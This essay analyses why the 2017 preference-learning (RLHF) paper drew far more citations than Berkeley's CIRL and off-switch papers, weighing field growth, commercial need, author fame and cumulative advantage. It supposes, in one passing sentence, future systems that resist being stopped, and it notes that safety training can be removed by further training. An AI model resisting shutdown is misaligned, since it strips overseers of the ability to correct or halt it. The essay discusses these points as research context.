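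People probably cite *Concrete Problems* because it names problems. Someone who works on any of the five can mention it in an opening sentence to explain why the subject matters, and the five extend into large areas of machine learning. One of them is how a system behaves when it meets data unlike its training data. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists the detection of such data among the notable clusters of safety research, along with algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning. (ETO is the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET that tracks research trends.)

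Introducing a method doesn't guarantee that a paper will be cited widely. Safe Sarsa, from the interruptibility paper, changes only one term in a standard algorithm, but hardly anyone seems to have adopted it.

The preference paper probably drew many of its citations because it offered a method that other researchers could use. Its citations labelled influential are about three times the off-switch paper's total citations and nearly four-fifths of the CIRL paper's total.

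### The boom in language-model research

*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast research on language models grew. It collected papers from four arXiv categories (language, machine learning, AI and computer vision) and kept those with at least one of 90 relevant keywords in the title or abstract.

| Period | arXiv papers collected | Papers with a keyword | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
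| 2022 | 52,642 | 5,726 | 11% |
| 2023 | 66,179 | 13,361 | 20% |
| 2024 | 85,645 | 27,700 | 32% |
| January–March 2025 | 22,791 | 8,688 | 38% |

The yearly number of papers with a keyword grew nearly fivefold between 2022 and 2024. The keyword filter is loose. Kostikova and colleagues had a language model read the abstracts, and it classified about a fifth of these papers as not mentioning language models. Excluding those leaves about 44,000 papers in a little over three years.

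A small share of the language-model papers in these categories could have supplied most of the preference paper's citations. If one in twenty cited it, and new ones kept appearing after March 2025 at the rate of that year's first quarter, they would have produced about 3,900 of its roughly 4,800 citations by June 2026. One in twenty is only an illustration, but the true share can't be much higher, because 6% would account for all of its citations.

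Growth on this scale gave the preference paper a great many potential readers. But the CIRL paper is also about learning what people want, and its citation count appears to have risen much more slowly, which suggests that this growth isn't the whole explanation.

The CIRL paper's subjects, AI safety and reward learning, were growing too, and it belongs to reward learning as much as the preference paper does. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that the yearly output of AI safety research, very broadly defined, roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) cites a CSET report from the year before ChatGPT became popular, which described reward learning as having grown explosively over the previous decade but still being less developed than research on robustness and interpretability.

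The CIRL paper might still have been in a part of the literature that grew more slowly. Many of its readers are in robotics, which was not one of the four categories that Kostikova and colleagues searched, so their figures can't show how fast that readership grew. But slow growth there wouldn't explain why language-model researchers mostly seem not to have cited the paper, when they could have cited it for the problem of learning what users want.

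Both Berkeley papers did well by the field's ordinary standards. In ETO's data, the average safety article has 28 citations and the average AI article has 16. The off-switch paper has 183, more than six times the safety average, although ETO counts citations differently and its articles are mostly newer.

### Preference learning before 2017

Christiano and colleagues begin their review of related work with ten earlier studies of reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. If researchers cited the paper for that idea, citations of the earlier studies should have grown too.

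One of the ten, *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), reports tests of its method on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. Another, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012), describes a system that shows an expert two short runs of behaviour that start from the same situation. The expert picks the better one, and the system then chooses the next pair to learn as much as possible from few questions. Someone who read only this description could easily mistake the system for the 2017 method.

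The methods differed in what they could learn. In Akrour's later papers, from 2012 and 2014, the reward was a weighted sum of features that the designers had chosen by hand. For a cleaning robot, the designers might choose the dirt collected, the distance travelled and the number of collisions, and people's choices would then set the three weights. If nobody had thought to include dirt dumped back on the floor, no set of weights could penalise it. A neural network can learn a reward without such a list, though it needs far more data. Christiano and colleagues used one, so they could work directly from the images in Atari games, without hand-chosen features.

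Wilson and colleagues also relied on hand-chosen features. They assumed that the expert had an ideal policy in mind and preferred whichever run was closer to it. In their experiments, a program made the choices based on this assumption. Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear whether the method would work on complex tasks or with real people.

The older methods also took more human time per comparison. In the later work by Akrour and colleagues, people compared whole runs of behaviour, which take longer to watch than clips of a second or two. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons but needed less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

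*Deep TAMER*, by Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, introduced a rival method at almost the same time. Presented at the AAAI conference in early 2018, it extended an older method, TAMER, to neural networks. A person watches the system act and gives it numerical feedback in real time. After 15 minutes of such feedback, a system had learned to play the Atari game Bowling. The preference paper was therefore not unique in combining human feedback with neural networks or with Atari games.

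The live-feedback paper reported on one game, while the preference paper covered many tasks. Live feedback was perhaps also less convenient, because it ties the person to the system's schedule. With recorded clips, contractors can judge behaviour later, while the system goes on training. This would have suited language models too, since people can read and compare written answers at any time. Convenience may explain why researchers chose one method over the other, but this is a guess.

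| Work | What the judge does | Test or scope | Citations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Expresses preferences between behaviours | One robot in a maze, two interacting robots | none |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Picks between two short runs from the same start | Experiments with a simulated judge | none |
| Warnell and colleagues, 2018 | Gives live numerical feedback | The Atari game Bowling | none |
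| Wirth and colleagues, 2017 | – | Survey of the earlier methods | 409 |
| Preference paper, 2017 | Picks between two recorded clips | Seven Atari games, eight robot tasks, new behaviours | about 4,800 |

The only citation count found for the older line of work is for its survey, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017). The survey describes the whole field in one framework and compares how much work each design requires from the human judge and the computer. It appeared in a respected journal in the same year as the preference paper. A page saved in April 2026 lists 409 citations for it but doesn't name the index. The preference paper has almost twelve times as many, and would still have nearly six times as many if the survey's true count were double.

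A survey is a natural source to cite for an idea, so its 409 citations suggest that most researchers who arrived after ChatGPT did not look for earlier work on the idea. That count is weaker evidence about the individual papers. *Deep TAMER* offered a new method for neural networks, so its citation count would be the best comparison.

Language-model researchers later undid two of the changes that had set the preference paper apart. Christiano and colleagues had stopped requiring that both clips start from the same situation, because it is hard to return a game or a robot to an arbitrary state. With a language model, the developer just enters the same prompt twice. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to the same prompt, which in this respect is closer to the 2012 design of Wilson and colleagues. They also judged complete answers instead of short clips, much as people had judged complete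 runs for Akrour and colleagues. Language-model papers still cited the preference paper, and they kept its neural reward model trained on real people's comparisons.

### Well-known authors

The CIRL paper has about four times as many citations as the off-switch paper, even though the same four people wrote both within a few months. Researchers may read a paper because they recognise a name on it, but if this mattered most, the two papers should have similar counts, so something about the papers themselves must have produced the difference.

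The test shows that authorship leaves a fourfold gap unexplained among papers from one university group, but it doesn't show whether the preference paper gained citations from its ties to OpenAI or DeepMind. Companies can publicise research, and their names lend it credibility. When ETO counted only highly cited safety articles, Google, which belongs to the same group of companies as DeepMind, moved to the top of its list of organisations, ahead of Stanford and MIT. This could be because people prefer to cite Google, or because Google can pay for larger experiments and hire researchers whose work would be highly cited anywhere.

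The interruptibility paper also had a DeepMind author and a great deal of press coverage, but few works build on it. Abbeel, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, listed OpenAI among his affiliations. A famous company's name on the first page was therefore not enough for a paper to be cited as much as the preference paper.

Amodei and Leike's present fame is a poor explanation for the preference paper's rise, because they became much better known after it was published, partly through the success of the methods they had worked on. In 2017, Russell had already co-written the standard AI textbook, and he and Abbeel were widely cited for their work on inverse reinforcement learning. Someone judging by reputation that year could reasonably have expected Berkeley's work to be cited more.

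The authors' later work may have mattered more than their reputations. Christiano and Leike applied their method to large language models at OpenAI. The Berkeley researchers were just as persistent and were still publishing on assistance games in 2025, but their method did not yet work on problems of that size. It is uncertain whether the preference method would have reached language models without its authors.

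### Training assistants before worrying about the switch

By 2022, companies had an immediate use for a method that made language models more helpful. No company had yet deployed an AI that customers couldn't switch off, so results about interruptions and off switches addressed a problem that few developers had faced.

The companies' own statements fit this explanation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of how AI companies shape their models' behaviour, says that all the leading laboratories use RLHF. It quotes OpenAI on making models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", and Google on using the technique "to further improve Bard", then its chatbot. It also cites an Anthropic paper on using RLHF to make assistants both helpful and harmless. Each company had a product to improve, and none of these reasons for using RLHF depends on a view about superintelligent machines.

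RLHF could be useful in this way without solving safety. According to the same analysis, people can remove the safety training fairly easily, for example by training the model further. A company may accept that weakness in a chatbot that otherwise answers better, but would find it much harder to accept in an off switch, which is worthless if a capable system can get around it.

Need alone cannot explain the gap either, because the CIRL paper aimed to meet the same need. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had named personal assistants as one use for a solution to CIRL. But CIRL games on the scale of a chatbot were still far too hard to solve, so developers used the preference paper's method, which already worked with large neural networks.

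The preference paper was probably ahead of both Berkeley papers before 2022, and demand for chatbots cannot explain a lead that existed before them. Early readers probably came to the paper for a method with published settings and results to beat. Commercial need is a much better explanation for the later growth.

A stricter test of whether need drives citations would be whether the off-switch and interruptibility papers gain readers as developers encounter systems that resist being stopped. There is little sign of this in recent papers, but it may be too early to tell. Even if the need arises, researchers may cite newer papers about language models instead of a game with one decision.

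### Citations that lead to more citations

Researchers often find papers through other papers' reference lists, so a paper that appears in many lists is easier to find and ends up in more of them. Sociologists and historians of science call this cumulative advantage. In 1968, Robert Merton argued for a version of it in which famous scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He named it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more.

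In 1976, Derek de Solla Price turned the idea into a mathematical model of citations. Each new reference goes to an existing paper with a probability proportional to

k + 1

where k is the number of citations that paper already has. The 1 gives uncited papers a chance to start. A paper with 99 citations is then ten times as likely to receive the next one as a paper with 9, because 100 is ten times 10. Repeated over many papers, the rule produces the familiar pattern in which a few works have thousands of citations and most have hardly any.

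Under this rule, two papers of the same kind each gain citations in proportion to the number they already have. The gap between them widens, but the ratio should stay about the same on average.

The preference paper's citation lead over the CIRL paper appears to have widened from about 4.3 to one to 6.6 to one. If the ratio had stayed at 4.3, the preference paper would have about 3,080 citations, around 1,700 fewer than Longterm Wiki lists. Price's simplest rule, under which papers gain citations in proportion to those they already have, predicts a constant ratio, so it leaves a large part of the recent growth unexplained.

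Price's rule also does not easily explain why newer papers overtake older ones. The CIRL paper became public a year before the preference paper and should have stayed ahead under the rule, but the preference paper overtook it. InstructGPT came out about five years after the preference paper and, according to rough figures, now has about four times as many citations.

Cumulative advantage may still have helped once the preference paper was ahead. A student who finds the same 2017 reference in three papers on RLHF will probably copy it, perhaps without reading it. A more complex version of Price's model, with separate pools of language-model and robotics papers, could also fit a widening ratio. But the ratio in that model would widen mainly because one pool grew faster, so this explanation would be hard to distinguish from field growth.

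Every new paper at NIPS 2017 started with few or no citations, and Paper Digest ranks the preference paper 15th among them by influence. Cumulative advantage can explain why a paper near the top stays there, but a model that treats all papers alike can't explain why this one reached the top group.

### Too familiar to cite

A method's success can also reduce citations to the paper that introduced it. People who use calculus do not cite Newton or Leibniz, because readers already know the method and accept it without a reference. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes such common knowledge that people stop mentioning its source. A later paper that explains the method well can speed this up, because readers cite the version they learned from.

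RLHF has many of the features that lead people to stop citing a method's original paper. Specialists know its short name without explanation, textbooks teach it, and company announcements treat it as an established technique. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites company documents for its claim about the laboratories' use of RLHF, which is reasonable because they are better evidence of current practice than a 2017 experiment. Such citations reflect how widely people use the method but don't add to the original paper's citation count.

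The process does not seem to have gone far by 2024. *SEAL* (2024), a paper on measuring errors in the data and reward models used for alignment training, states that Christiano and colleagues formulated RLHF. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) cites them for it in its opening, then argues that the approach is "woefully insufficient" for safe and ethical AI. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a critique by Casper and colleagues, dates RLHF to 2017 but notes that its parts (asking for preferences, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy) are older.

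Two of these three works mainly criticise the method. When a technique is widely used, people who want to expose its faults cite it too. In the papers that Kostikova and colleagues collected, work on the limitations of language models grew even faster than work on language models as a whole, and by early 2025 it made up about 30% of the total. Critics usually have to say exactly what they are criticising, so they have more reason than ordinary users to name the source. As a result, people may keep citing the preference paper for longer.

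Three papers that cite the preference paper cannot show how many others discuss RLHF without citing it. A citation index cannot show this either, because it records only the references that papers include. The best measure would be the yearly share of papers mentioning RLHF that cite the preference paper. A falling share would suggest that RLHF had become familiar enough to mention without a citation, or that papers were citing InstructGPT and DPO instead.

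In either case, familiarity lowers the preference paper's citation count, so it cannot explain the paper's lead. The lead would presumably be larger if everyone who used the method cited the paper.

### Ranking the explanations

Ordered by how well the evidence supports them as causes of the gap, the explanations come out as follows.

| Explanation | Main evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
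| A method that worked on large problems | Far more citations than the CIRL paper or the survey of earlier preference methods, and many more that build on the work | Comparison |
| Growth of language-model research | Papers nearly quintupled in two years | Measured growth, but an inferred link to the citations |
| Immediate commercial need | The leading laboratories all use RLHF | Mostly conjecture, supported by timing |
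| Cumulative advantage | A known general pattern, which does not fit the widening ratio in its simplest form | Conjecture |
| Prominent authors | A fourfold difference between two papers by the same four people | Comparison, mostly against |
| The idea alone | 409 citations for the survey of earlier work | Comparison, mostly against |

The method comes first because it helps explain both periods: researchers could use it before 2022, and it was ready when companies wanted to train assistants. But a safety paper can be cited about as often for other reasons, as *Concrete Problems* was after describing an important problem in general terms. The CIRL paper did the same in the same month but was not as successful, perhaps because readers had to follow a game-theoretic model to see the point. The only evidence for this explanation is the two papers themselves.

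It is less certain that growth mattered more than need. The two causes overlap, since research on language models grew partly because companies had found a use for them, and growth ranks higher mainly because Kostikova and colleagues could count it. Neither would have helped the preference paper much if its method had worked only on small problems. Without the boom, it might have remained a well-known paper in reinforcement learning, with a much smaller lead over the CIRL paper.

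The idea's low ranking is the most open to revision because it depends on a single citation count, for a survey. If *Deep TAMER* had several thousand citations, learning from human feedback with neural networks would look like the attraction, and the particular method of comparing clips would matter less.
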